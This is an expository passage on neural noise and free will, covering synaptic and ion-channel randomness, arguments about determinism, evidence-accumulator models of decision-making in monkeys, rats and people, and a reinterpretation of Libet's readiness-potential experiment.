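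Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to a synapse, a tiny gap between that neuron and another. There the change in voltage opens channels that let calcium into the end of the fibre. The calcium can make a vesicle, a small bubble of chemical transmitter, fuse with the membrane and empty into the gap. The transmitter opens channels in the second neuron and pushes its voltage up or down. If enough upward pushes arrive together, the second neuron fires a spike.

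Often no vesicle fuses, and the spike has no effect on the other side of the synapse. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* puts the average probability of release at synapses in the brain between 0.2 and 0.8, with experiments in living animals pointing to the low end. If ten spikes reach a neuron at about the same moment, typically two to eight of them release transmitter, but none or all ten could. Successful releases also vary in strength, partly because some vesicles hold more transmitter than others.

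Much of this irregularity comes from ion channels, protein pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. A channel is either open or closed, and according to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, it switches in less than a microsecond. The surrounding voltage and chemicals affect how likely a channel is to be open. Physiologists can record the current through a single channel, but nobody has found any regularity in when it switches. In *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, Braun (2021) attributes the switching to Brownian motion, the jostling of molecules by heat, because the switching depends strongly on temperature.

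Braun remarks that an engineer might lose his job for building a random component into such a basic control. But no living thing can avoid the random fluctuations that heat causes, and some make use of them. In the organs sharks use to sense electric fields, the voltage of the receptor cells rises and falls rhythmically, peaking very close to the level that triggers a spike. Random fluctuations push some peaks over that level and leave others short of it, so a very weak field can noticeably change how often the cells fire.

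### Averaging and amplification

This matters to a decision only if the variation spreads beyond the synapse, and averaging works against that. If each arriving spike has a 0.3 probability of releasing transmitter, independently of the others, the number of releases typically varies by the amounts in the table (one standard deviation).

| Spikes arriving | Average number of releases | Typical variation | Variation as a share of the average |
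|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 14.5 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 46 | 1.5% |

A gas keeps a steady temperature because the irregular motions of its molecules average out. Noise from ion channels averages out too, so a thousand channels produce a smoother current than a hundred. *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing* treats this noise as too small to matter in most models of how networks might use randomness. Without input from other cells, a neuron's voltage wanders by only microvolts, and those models need fluctuations of millivolts. A neuron's response to arriving spikes varies much more.

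Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how reliably neurons in slices of rat cortex repeat their spikes. Spike timing was imprecise when they stimulated a cell with a constant current, but when the current fluctuated as natural input does, the spikes came at the same times on each repetition, to within a millisecond. The current went straight into the cell, bypassing the synapses, so the result suggests that a neuron's own firing mechanism is fairly dependable and that most of the variability comes from its input. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) found evidence that this is also true in living animals.

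Random opening of ion channels may explain why spikes are imprecise under constant current. Schneidman, Freedman and Segev (1998) simulated a patch of membrane and reproduced the difference in spike precision between constant and fluctuating input when the model's ion channels opened at random, but not when they followed deterministic rules. This is probably because a constant current raises the voltage slowly to the firing threshold, where a few channels opening early or late can change the timing, whereas a sharp rise in current quickly takes the voltage past the threshold. Small noise can therefore matter near a threshold even if it is harmless most of the time.

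Whole networks can also amplify differences. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those did the same, there would be 784 in the next round and nearly 22,000 in the one after. Activity doesn't explode like this, because some neurons inhibit others, but the pattern of spikes can quickly become very different, as in the chaos of the billiard table. London and colleagues argue that the cortex must therefore be very noisy, and that it probably carries information in how often neurons fire and not in the exact timing of their spikes. A firing rate is an average, so it can stay steady while individual spikes vary.

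*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes a detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex. Random transmitter release made the activity diverge rapidly from one run to the next, but a weak outside signal could briefly make the spikes reliable again. So even if chance at a synapse changes which neurons fire a moment later, it may not affect what the animal does. Chance seems most likely to affect a decision when the options are nearly tied.

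### Chance or only complexity

Some apparent noise disappears when scientists measure more of what is happening. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were touching things with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came within brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would have if the spikes had come at random, and often as little as is theoretically possible. Researchers who hadn't tracked the touches might have taken much of this activity for noise.

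Strict rules can also produce spikes that look random. *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* describes a model whose output neurons fire deterministically, yet their spikes closely resemble a random sequence even when there is no external noise.

A single ion channel is harder to explain this way, since there is no network of other cells where the cause could be hidden. But Brownian motion isn't necessarily chance. In classical physics, earlier collisions determine how the molecules that jostle the channel move, so heat could make it switch unpredictably even in a completely determined world. Braun thinks we don't need quantum mechanics to explain the randomness. Thermal motion may be enough to explain how channels behave, but it doesn't show that a channel that opened could have stayed closed.

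In *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, Balaguer (2009) reports what several neuroscientists told him about whether this noise is real chance. Peter Dayan saw "some fundamental randomness for which people nearly have evidence" in the channels. Sebastian Seung considered it a question for physics. Christof Koch said nobody knew how much of the variation came from magnified quantum events and how much from heat and ordinary statistics.

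### The argument from physics

Potter and colleagues think physics clearly shows that the variation is real chance. Much of their argument is against near-determinism, the view that there is chance among the smallest particles but practically none in things as large as neurons. Honderich holds a view of this kind, and Dennett has suggested that quantum effects might cancel each other out. Potter and colleagues call the arguments for near-determinism "Las Vegas arguments" because they are supposed to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there.

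Their own argument begins with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which implies that the more definite a particle's position is, the less definite its momentum is. They take this to be a fact about the particle itself, not about our measurements. The equations of quantum mechanics then give only the probabilities of the possible outcomes. When the particle interacts with something, one outcome happens, apparently at random.

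They then consider three reasons for thinking that larger things escape this. The first is that classical physics proved determinism. According to the historian Marij van Strien, it never did; physicists expected determinism and later adopted it as a working principle. The second is decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings removes quantum interference from a system. Decoherence explains why nobody sees a cat that is both alive and dead, but not why one outcome occurs instead of another. The third is that chance effects average out. They accept this for simple cases, such as the orbits of planets over a few centuries, but think it fails in chaotic systems, such as the weather and the brain.

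They also argue that exact states don't exist even in classical physics. Giving a ball's position exactly would normally take infinitely many decimal places, but a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, so beyond some decimal place there is no fact about where the ball is. In a chaotic system, what happens later depends on those missing decimals. In one simulation, the paths of three black holes depended on differences smaller than the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which physicists doubt that distance has any meaning.

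Potter and colleagues think indefiniteness is everywhere, all the time. A large molecule in a cell undergoes about 10¹⁴ collisions a second, and they hold that each is slightly undetermined. This counts against the usual libertarian question of where in a decision the causal gap must be. But even if chance is everywhere, averaging removes its effects in some places and thresholds magnify them in others, so it still makes sense to ask where chance makes a difference.

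### What a determinist can still say

This is a good argument against the assumption that neurons must be deterministic because they are large, but it is less conclusive as a proof of chance. Potter and colleagues say that Bell's theorem seems to rule out hidden variables, meaning unknown facts that would settle which quantum outcome occurs. Balaguer points out that it doesn't rule out all of them, and that John Bell himself favoured a deterministic theory of the kind David Bohm had proposed. Given some further assumptions, the theorem rules out hidden variables that act only locally. It doesn't rule out Bohm's theory, in which particles always have exact positions, because that theory allows influences to act instantly at a distance.

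On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality, and reality as a whole develops deterministically. Potter and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why only one outcome occurs in the universe we experience. Its defenders can answer that the observers in every branch see only one outcome. Balaguer thinks there is no good evidence for any of these accounts, deterministic or not.

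The argument about decimal places also has a gap. A computer holds a finite amount of information, yet the chess programs discussed earlier play the same games after every restart. Finite information leads to chance only if nature follows something like the smooth equations of classical physics and the missing decimals are undetermined. A world with a finite number of possible states could have laws that fix each state from the one before.

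Honderich argues for determinism from everyday experience. He has never seen a spoon levitate at breakfast, and every event he has known, leaving aside the disputed case of choices, seemed to have an explanation. Balaguer answers with an example in which Jack and Jill are both exposed to chickenpox but only Jack catches it. A hidden physical difference may have determined this, but a determinist needs evidence that it did, not just an account of how it could have. The spoon is also a much more favourable example for Honderich than a neuron close to its firing threshold, because a spoon has so many atoms that their irregularities average out.

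The physicist Max Tegmark calculated that in a warm, wet brain, any quantum superposition (a state that combines several possibilities) would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take at least a thousandth of a second to do anything, ten billion times longer. Tegmark was arguing against Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who think the brain works as a quantum computer. Balaguer replies that even if Tegmark is right, an undetermined event in a few molecules could still make the difference in whether a synapse releases transmitter.

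Balaguer doesn't claim that this happens, only that nobody has given a good reason to deny it. His theory of free will also requires more than chance at a synapse. The undetermined event has to be part of a torn decision, not come before it, and it has to leave the tied options about equally likely. So experiments could show that transmitter release is truly random without showing that anyone has free will in his sense.

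### Palmer's late-arriving details

Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, accepts that tiny differences grow but thinks this is compatible with determinism. He calculates that if a billiard ball's position is uncertain by one Planck length, its direction becomes completely uncertain after about 16 collisions with other balls. So what we see constantly depends on details too small for anyone ever to measure. Palmer proposes that these details needn't have been there since the Big Bang.

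Palmer illustrates this with a row of digits. At each moment the rightmost digit drops off and the others move one place to the right. Digits on the right stand for things large enough to affect us, and those further left for details below the Planck length. A digit three places to the left of the boundary between them makes no difference to us until three moments later. Palmer suggests that each digit gets its value only when it is about to matter, which he calls just-in-time initialisation. To us, this would look exactly like a row that had been complete from the start. He concludes that determinism could be true without the Big Bang having settled what we do.

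This probably no longer counts as determinism. If nothing in the past fixed a new digit that affects what Nora does, then the past and the laws allowed more than one future. Palmer thinks that cause and effect in time may not apply below the Planck length, so he could say that the digit has no past. But Nora does have a past, and it would still leave her future open, just as chance would.

Palmer also answers Sam Harris, who asked how a random release of neurotransmitter could make his second cup of coffee a free choice. Palmer thinks Harris has described someone who doesn't care whether he has the coffee. Someone who wants it because it has made him feel better in the past might have a 90% chance of choosing it, with unpredictable noise accounting for the remaining 10%. Palmer argues that using noise this way saves energy and keeps people from getting stuck when they can't compare their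 options.

Palmer adds that if we think there is a 40% chance that the riskier of two options is better, it is rational to choose it 40% of the time. If the stakes are equal, this is a mistake, because always choosing the likelier option would be right 60% of the time and his method only 52%. Occasional gambles may still be worthwhile for learning. As with Nora's one-in-ten chance of accepting job A, the person's experience and wishes determine only the odds of each choice.

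### Tse: setting the criteria for later firing

The neuroscientist Peter Tse thinks the brain can use randomness without leaving everything to chance. In *Two Types of Libertarian Free Will are Realized in the Human Brain*, he starts from the fact that a neuron fires only when enough spikes reach it at about the same time. Which spikes are enough depends on the strengths of its synapses, which other neurons can change within milliseconds. Current activity can therefore set the criteria that later input must meet.

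Usually many inputs could meet the criteria, and random variation in the timing of spikes affects which one does. A person asked to name a female politician with red hair might say Angela Merkel, and might say Margaret Thatcher if the same moment were replayed. Neither answer was determined, but the request ruled out most others. Tse traces the randomness to events involving single atoms, such as the magnesium atoms that block some receptors.

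He uses this to answer Strawson. He agrees that a thought can't change the brain activity it consists of, because it would then be causing itself, but says it can change the criteria for what the brain does next. Tse gives the example of a New Year's resolution. Someone disgusted by his own lack of integrity decides to improve it, and by chance he thinks of being more honest before he thinks of being less greedy. If he keeps the resolution, he will gradually become a different kind of chooser. Tse holds him responsible for the aim, but not fully responsible for which resolution he happened to make.

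*A strange conception of free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2013) objects that we don't know whether quantum effects change the firing of neurons, let alone behaviour. In *Neural Basis of Free Will*, a review of Tse's 2013 book, Bishop complains that Tse describes neurons as if they were people. A neuron that "assesses" its input just fires when its voltage passes a threshold. Words like "criteria" can make this sound like a judgement before anyone has explained how judging comes about.

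Jaegwon Kim argued that if physical causes are sufficient for every physical event, mental events have nothing left to cause. Tse replies that in an indeterministic world, physical causes aren't sufficient for any particular outcome, so the information in the brain could make a difference. Neil Levy and Bishop both answer that physics can be complete without being deterministic, since physical causes alone might set the odds of each outcome.

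Levy and Bishop seem right that chance alone doesn't create a role for the mind. Tse could reply more simply that synaptic strengths are physical causes and that setting them is part of thinking. But this reply doesn't depend on indeterminism, because a determined brain could also set criteria now for what it will do later. It also doesn't stop Strawson's regress, since Tse says we set some criteria and not others because of the kind of agent we are.

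### Two Noras

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, raise a problem for quantum theories of free will. They think an agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to compare possible actions and reliably carry out the best one. Comparing actions requires copying the model and imagining a different action in each copy, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state. They conclude that agents need ordinary, copyable information, and that anyone who adds a quantum ingredient has to explain what it contributes. Their account allows choices to be partly random, but not entirely random.

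Suppose two Noras have the same memories, wishes and synapses. In the first Nora's brain, whether a vesicle releases its transmitter is sometimes a matter of real chance. In the second Nora's brain, physical facts that nobody could ever detect always determine whether it does. Both Noras compare the pay, the work and the people, and both would change their minds for a good enough reason.

Only the first Nora could have chosen differently given exactly the same past and laws. But if she accepts job B because one vesicle released its transmitter and another didn't, those events are no more her doing than the hidden facts are the second Nora's. Both Noras care about the same things and respond to reasons in the same way, so if the choice is more fully the first Nora's own, it must be because of something she does with the open future that the second Nora can't do.

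## The moving dots: noise in the weighing of evidence

Both Noras have noisy brains, whether or not the noise is due to chance, and both have to stop thinking at some point and choose. If either stops too early, a small fluctuation may determine her choice. Much of what neuroscientists know about this comes from a task in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting.

### A cloud of dots and two lights

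Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, trained five rhesus monkeys to look at a fixed point while dots flickered in a circular patch to one side. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, and the rest appeared at random places. After a second or two the patch disappeared and two lights came on. The monkey looked at one of them to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right. The task is easy when all the dots move together, but the monkey can only guess when none do.

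The researchers focused on the middle temporal area, or MT, a part of the visual cortex where over 90% of neurons respond best to motion in a particular direction. One cell may fire fastest for rightward motion and another for leftward. When the researchers destroyed a small patch of MT with a toxin, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction as well as before. Its judgment of motion worsened only on the side of its view that the patch served, and it could still judge the tilt of a stationary pattern. With practice, the monkey recovered within a week.

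They also compared single neurons with the whole animal, using a hypothetical observer who sees only the spikes of one neuron and of a twin that responds to the opposite direction. The observer always chooses the direction favored by whichever neuron fired more. In one session this observer would have been right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together, while the monkey needed 6.1% to do as well.

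A monkey can do worse than one of its own neurons partly because the neurons share some of their noise. A cortical neuron that produces ten spikes on average in a quarter of a second will typically produce anything from two to eighteen. Because this variation is weakly correlated from one neuron to the next, averaging over many neurons improves the ratio of signal to noise only about threefold, according to Shadlen and Roskies (2012), in *The Neurobiology of Decision-Making and Responsibility*. So a good deal of noise gets through to the decision.

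Finally, on half the trials the researchers passed a weak current into a cluster of MT neurons that respond to the same direction of motion, and this shifted the monkeys' judgments. When Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready, stimulation sped up choices in the neurons' direction and slowed choices in the opposite direction, as extra evidence for the neurons' direction would.

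MT neurons fire at a roughly steady rate while the dots move, so they don't add up the evidence. Neurons in another region, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), seem to reflect the sum. An LIP neuron is active when the monkey plans to look at a particular spot. As evidence for that spot mounts, the neuron fires faster, and its firing rate climbs more steeply when the motion is stronger. Either way, the rate reaches about the same level some 70 milliseconds before the eyes move. Shadlen and Roskies infer a stopping rule, which is roughly that the monkey chooses right once the neurons for rightward motion have each produced about six more spikes than those for leftward motion.

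This doesn't prove that the decision happens in LIP. *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations* reports that silencing the parietal cortex of rats had only a minor effect when they had to judge which of two speakers had played more clicks, but strong effects on trials without evidence, when either answer earned a reward. In rats, at least, this region seems to matter more for free choices than for adding up sounds.

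### A noisy running total

The accumulator model describes this process mathematically. Abraham Wald developed the idea in the 1940s as a statistical method for deciding between alternatives, and it played a key part in British wartime code-breaking.

A running total starts at zero, and each moment's evidence adds to it or subtracts from it. The total moves towards the better-supported option at an average speed v, called the drift, which is higher when the evidence is stronger. Noise of size s makes the total jitter on the way. There are thresholds at +a and −a, and whichever the total reaches first settles the choice. Then:

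chance of the favoured choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time to choose = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and tanh(x) rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows from 0.

The first formula comes from the quantity exp(−2vx/s²), where x is the running total. The drift tends to lower this quantity and the noise tends to raise it by exactly as much, so its average stays at its starting value, 1. At the end x is either a, with chance p, or −a, with chance 1 − p. So p × exp(−2av/s²) + (1 − p) × exp(2av/s²) = 1, and solving for p gives the formula. With this p, the total ends on average at a(2p − 1), which equals a × tanh(av/s²). The total moves by v per unit of time on average, so dividing by v gives the mean time, which is the second formula.

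The table shows what happens when v and s are both 1, except in the last column, which shows the mean time when the evidence is evenly balanced and v is 0.

| Threshold a | Chance of the favoured choice | Mean time | Mean time with balanced evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.93 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 2.99 | 9 |

The noise is the same in every row, but it matters much less when the threshold is high, because it tends to average out over a long run of evidence. A higher threshold also makes decisions slower. The odds of the favoured choice are exp(2av/s²) to 1, so doubling the threshold squares them. Suppose Nora's mind works like this, and her reasons make her nine times as likely to accept job B as job A. If she doubled her threshold, the odds would become 81 to 1, and she would take about 2.4 times as long. Thinking for longer would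 therefore give her most of the benefit of the pill that would make her choose whatever she judged better. Nobody has shown that people choose jobs this way, though Shadlen and Roskies think similar mechanisms are probably at work in social and economic decisions.

When v is 0, noise alone determines the choice. Each option has a 0.5 chance of being chosen whatever the threshold, and the mean decision time is a²/s², which increases with the threshold. This is roughly the situation in the torn decisions where Balaguer looks for freedom. In such a decision, Nora's threshold affects how long she takes but not her chance of choosing either job.

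The model also predicts that more noise makes decisions faster as well as less accurate. If s doubles while v and a stay at 1, the chance of the favoured choice falls from 0.88 to 0.62 and the mean time falls from 0.76 to 0.24, because a total that jitters more reaches a threshold sooner. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) tested this in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence* by changing the dots in a way that mimics adding unbiased noise to the motion areas of the brain. Monkeys and people decided faster and were more confident. So feeling sure of a choice is a poor sign that the evidence, rather than the noise, settled it.

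### Mistakes that look like noise

The formulas are the same wherever the noise comes from, but its source matters to whether a decision is one's own. Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, separated two possible sources. Rats heard clicks from a speaker on each side, then poked their noses into a port on the side that had played more. People did the same task with headphones, or watched flashing bars instead. Because the researchers knew exactly when each click came, they could distinguish noise in the memory of the total, which would build up with time, from noise in taking in each click, which would build up with the number of clicks.

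In 13 of the 19 rats and in all the people, the best estimate of memory noise was zero. Nearly all the variation came in with the clicks. For a typical rat, a click counted as one on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, compared with 0.7 for people. The researchers also compared trials that differed in length but matched in the number of clicks on each side. Memory noise should have made performance worse on the longer trials, but an example rat did better on them. The model predicted this once it allowed for clicks in quick succession having less effect.

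This doesn't show whether the rats misheard the clicks or added them up badly. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues designed a task that could distinguish these errors. Participants saw between 2 and 16 cards, each showing a tilted pattern, and judged which deck they came from. Each card was weak evidence, because the decks overlapped. On some trials, people only had to judge the tilt of the last card, and they were accurate to within about 2.4 degrees. Poor eyesight alone could explain their errors about the decks only if their tilt judgments had been off by 21 degrees. So most of the errors arose in interpreting and combining the cards, and about 30% of the information in each card was lost.

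Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, had argued that much variation of this kind isn't noise. In their example, a politician gets weekly approval ratings from two polling companies, one of which asks 900 people and the other 100. The politician should give the first poll nine times the weight of the second, but assumes that they are equally good and takes the average. If true approval stays at 60%, the properly weighted figure will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points and the simple average by about 2.6. The politician's arithmetic isn't random, but it follows the same wrong rule every week, and that rule magnifies the chance variation in who was polled.

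Beck and colleagues think complicated tasks force the brain to use wrong rules, since working out the best answer would take far too long. Adding neurons can average out their independent noise, but it can't correct a wrong rule, which can cause errors even without noise. A system with a simplified model of a handwritten 2 will mistake the same tilted 2s for 3s every time it sees them. In the dots task, MT neurons probably suit natural scenes better than flickering dots, and stopping at a threshold wastes any later evidence.

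Drugowitsch and colleagues' results support only part of this. The researchers also found that the trouble lies in inference, but consistent departures from the best rule explained only a third of it. The other two-thirds looked random. "Random" here means unexplained, because it could still come from rules too complicated for the researchers to detect.

If Nora accepts the wrong job because she always gives too much weight to what her uncle thinks, the mistake expresses something about her that a mistake caused by a stray neural spike wouldn't. She could also correct it if someone pointed it out. So the more of the variation in our choices comes from wrong rules, the less of it the luck objection applies to.

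The accumulator model is less secure than its success suggests. In *Probing the role of sequential sampling and integration in decisions*, Hajimohammadi, Mohr and colleagues (2026) showed 16 people two overlaid striped patterns for 1.6 seconds and asked which had the higher contrast. Without telling them, the researchers let the difference last only 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 seconds on many trials. Accuracy improved the longer the difference lasted, which would happen if people add up evidence, but also if they watch for a single extreme moment and go with that. Models of both kinds fitted the answers equally well. Scalp recordings ruled out some alternatives and showed that people used a threshold, but one model without any adding up still did about as well as the accumulator.

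If people do decide based on a single extreme moment, one burst of noise can settle a choice, and no later evidence makes up for it. But both models have a threshold, and a stricter one makes the choice depend less on noise.

### Choosing how much noise to allow

Shadlen and Roskies base an account of responsibility on this threshold. While libertarians often ask whether noise gives people alternatives, Shadlen and Roskies argue that noise in the brain requires people to adopt policies on matters such as how much accuracy to give up for speed, how much weight to give different kinds of information and how seriously to treat various errors. These policies help explain why two people in the same circumstances choose differently, and people can often change them.

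Their example is about three doctors. Doctor A values speed and makes a hasty, wrong diagnosis. Doctor B values accuracy, takes her time and saves her patient. Doctor C also values accuracy, but his patient is bleeding and he acts too late. B and C have the same policy, and we judge them differently because it suited only one of the situations. If B's patient had died through bad luck, we would have no reason to blame her. So we assess the policy and how well the doctor fitted it to the case.

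This is a partial answer to the luck objection. Noise may have settled which diagnosis Doctor A made that morning, but her low threshold allowed it to. If she objects that noise also produced her policy, Shadlen and Roskies reply that medical training should give doctors policies that noise, emotion and lack of sleep don't easily disturb. They would be inclined to excuse her, however, if a drug had altered the mechanism that sets her threshold.

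The answer holds whether or not the noise is due to chance. A doctor in a determined world faces the same uncertainty, because she can't trace the noise in her brain to its causes and subtract it. So both Noras need a threshold, and either can set it carelessly.

However, being able to adjust a policy can't be enough for responsibility. *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic environment* describes rats that learned to discount older clicks when the right answer kept changing, and that adjusted the rate of discounting to suit the conditions, yet nobody blames a rat for a bad policy. Presumably the doctors differ from rats because they can understand what a patient stands to lose from a hasty diagnosis, which is part of the responsiveness to moral reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require.

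People may also be bad at adjusting for noise in their own thinking. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019), Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues asked people to judge the average tilt of a set of striped patterns. People allowed for the noise in what they saw but not for the noise that came from combining the patterns into an average. Shadlen and Roskies can reply that nobody needs to know about the noise, because someone who keeps making mistakes can slow down. That works for a doctor who finds out what happened to her patients, but Nora will take one job and never learn how the other would have gone.

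A policy needn't be conscious either. Shadlen and Roskies think it plausible that people are responsible for unconscious decisions that follow from policies that express who they are. An example Shadlen uses to discuss consciousness also fits here. In *Conscious and nonconscious thought* (2026), he describes a mother who sleeps through loud traffic but wakes at her baby's faint cry. Although she doesn't choose to wake, her waking reflects what she cares about.

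### The causes of a policy

One objection is that policies have causes too. Doctor A is hasty because of her temperament, her teachers and the hospitals she has worked in. If she once decided to be quick, she relied on an earlier policy about what matters in a doctor, and Strawson can ask where that policy came from. Pereboom could retell the story of Plum with neuroscientists setting his threshold at birth, so that he stops thinking as soon as a selfish reason has built up a small lead. Shadlen and Roskies concede that their account may not persuade a hard incompatibilist, since any argument against responsibility for choices applies equally to policies.

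Shadlen goes further than Roskies. He thinks policies are "orphaned from the chain of cause and effect" that produced them. A neuron's spike doesn't carry a record of its exact inputs, so the brain can't trace its states back to their causes. He and Roskies compare this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's view of species. Evolution could have gone countless other ways, so we can't fully explain zebras as early vertebrates plus the mechanism of evolution. Biologists therefore treat zebras as real things in their own right. Perhaps policies are similarly real, and a good place to stop when we ask who is responsible.

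The comparison supports treating policies as real, but it doesn't show that they are independent of their causes. If we know only that two numbers add up to twelve, we can't tell whether they were five and seven or four and eight, but two particular numbers still produced the sum. A zebra can also be real without being the origin of its stripes. Shadlen has a separate reason for thinking that earlier causes don't fully determine a policy: he takes the tiny differences that chaos magnifies to be real indeterminacy, as Potter and colleagues do. If he is right, the policy would be partly a matter of chance, but that wouldn't make it any more Doctor A's doing.

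The policy account therefore offers control, and often expression, but not ultimate origin. The control is useful because Doctor A can raise her threshold when we tell her she was too quick. So it makes sense to criticise her, even if Pereboom is right that she doesn't deserve to suffer for being too quick.

### Noise before the evidence arrives

The running total in the formulas starts at exactly zero, but a real brain is already active when the evidence arrives. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) describes a simulation of 500 neurons by Rolls and Gustavo Deco, in which two groups of 40 neurons each represent one of two options. The neurons within a group excite one another, and the two groups inhibit each other through other cells. Both groups fire slowly at first. When evidence arrives, one group's activity rises sharply and suppresses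 the other's, and the network stays in that state.

Rolls and Deco gave the two groups of neurons equal evidence, so each won about half the time. They could predict the winner more than 68% of the time from random differences in firing just before the evidence arrived.

Rolls concludes that the brain is to some extent non-deterministic, but by this he means that it has statistical fluctuations, which we have been calling noise. Predicting a choice from earlier noise also doesn't support the idea that the choice was open until the last moment. The noise seems instead to give one option a small head start, which may or may not be due to chance.

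Raising the threshold also reduces the effect of a head start. Suppose the evidence is balanced and the running total starts at 0.36 instead of 0. It will reach +1 before −1 in 68% of cases, about the rate in the simulation. With thresholds at +2 and −2, the figure falls to 59%. If someone waits longer before deciding, her decision depends less on the state she happened to be in when the question came up.

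Rolls is more worried about noise at a higher level. He thinks we have two main routes to action. One is fast and follows immediate rewards and habits, many of them set up by our genes. The other, for which he reserves the term "free will", uses language to plan several steps ahead. Since the two often conflict and are about equally strong, he expects noise to help determine which one we follow. When we follow the fast route, we may still explain the action as if planning had produced it. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage confidently give reasons for actions that something else triggered, and Rolls thinks healthy people may sometimes do the same.

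If so, a person could sincerely claim a decision as her own when noise had caused a habit to produce it. Rolls proposes this but has no experiment showing how often it happens. It would matter less for some habits than for others. A doctor who has trained herself for years to check twice acts on her own policy when habit takes over, even if her account of why she checked this time is made up. But a man who has decided to stop drinking, and whose hand reaches for the glass because a few neurons happened to fire early, has good reason to say that he didn't choose it. This is also one of the cases in which his later explanation is least likely to mention the noise.

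## The flexed wrist: noise in the timing of an action

A drinker whose hand reaches for the glass because a few neurons fired early may believe afterwards that he chose to reach. In 1983 the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet published an experiment that seemed to show that everyone is in this position. It suggested that the brain starts producing a movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it, and many people have taken this to show that free will is an illusion. This threat to free will is a form of bypassing, the idea that our conscious decisions make no difference to what we do, and it doesn't depend on whether the brain is determined.

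### Libet's clock

Libet asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment. They watched a spot move quickly round a clock face, and after each flex they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity throughout.

One such recording is too noisy to show much, so Libet lined up about forty of them at the moment of movement and averaged them. The average showed the readiness potential, the slow build-up over the motor areas that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered in 1965. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before. Errors in reading the clock seemed too small to explain the gap, since people who used it to time a touch on the skin were wrong by only about 50 milliseconds on average.

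Libet concluded that the brain unconsciously begins a voluntary act and that the person becomes aware of it later. He thought a person could still consciously veto the movement in the short time after the urge appears, so free will consists in stopping acts rather than starting them. Others have called this "free won't".

Alfred Mele objects that the early activity need not be a decision, because people often feel inclined to do something before they decide to do it. The activity 550 milliseconds before the movement could be the start of an inclination, or general preparation, and the decision could come at about 200 milliseconds, when people say it does. One of Libet's experiments on the veto supports this objection. He asked people to prepare to move at a set time and then not to move. They produced a similar build-up until shortly before the set time, although they knew all along that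 they weren't going to move.

Libet also kept and averaged only recordings that ended in a movement, so his method could not show whether the same activity often rises and fades without one. If it does, it can hardly be a decision to move.

### How averaging makes a slope

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, worked out what the early activity might be instead. They used an accumulator like the one for the moving dots, with a running total and a threshold. But Libet's task gives people no evidence to add up, because they are supposed to move for no particular reason. So in this model the total collects noise, plus a slight constant push that stands for the participant's knowledge that she shouldn't wait for ever. It also leaks, like a bucket with a hole in it. In each small step of time Δt, the total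 x changes by

(I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

where I is the push, k the rate of leaking, c the size of the noise and ξ a new random number at each step.

They set I to 0.11, k to 0.5 and c to 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298. Without noise, the total would climb to I/k, which is 0.22, and stay there, because the leak would then cancel the push. That is below the threshold, so the push never causes a movement by itself. Noise moves the total up and down around 0.22, typically by about 0.1, until a fluctuation carries it over 0.298 and the person moves.

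A smooth build-up then appears in the average for the following reasons:

1. The total drifts up and down all the time, whether or not a movement follows.
2. It drifts slowly, so if it is high now, it was probably fairly high half a second ago.
3. A movement happens only when the total reaches the threshold, so every recording that the researchers keep ends at a high point.
4. When they line the recordings up at that point, the totals all agree at the end. Further back they agree less and less, and the ups and downs cancel out.
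5. The average is therefore a curve that climbs to the threshold, even if hardly any single recording looks like it.

Tossing a fair coin produces the same effect. Start a counter at 0, add one for heads, subtract one for tails and stop when it reaches 3. One toss before the end, the counter was at 2. Two tosses before the end it was at 1, since the game would already have ended at 3. Three tosses before the end it was at 0 or 2, and more often at 0. If we line up many games by their last toss and average them, the average climbs steadily towards 3, although every toss was fair and nothing was steering the counter.

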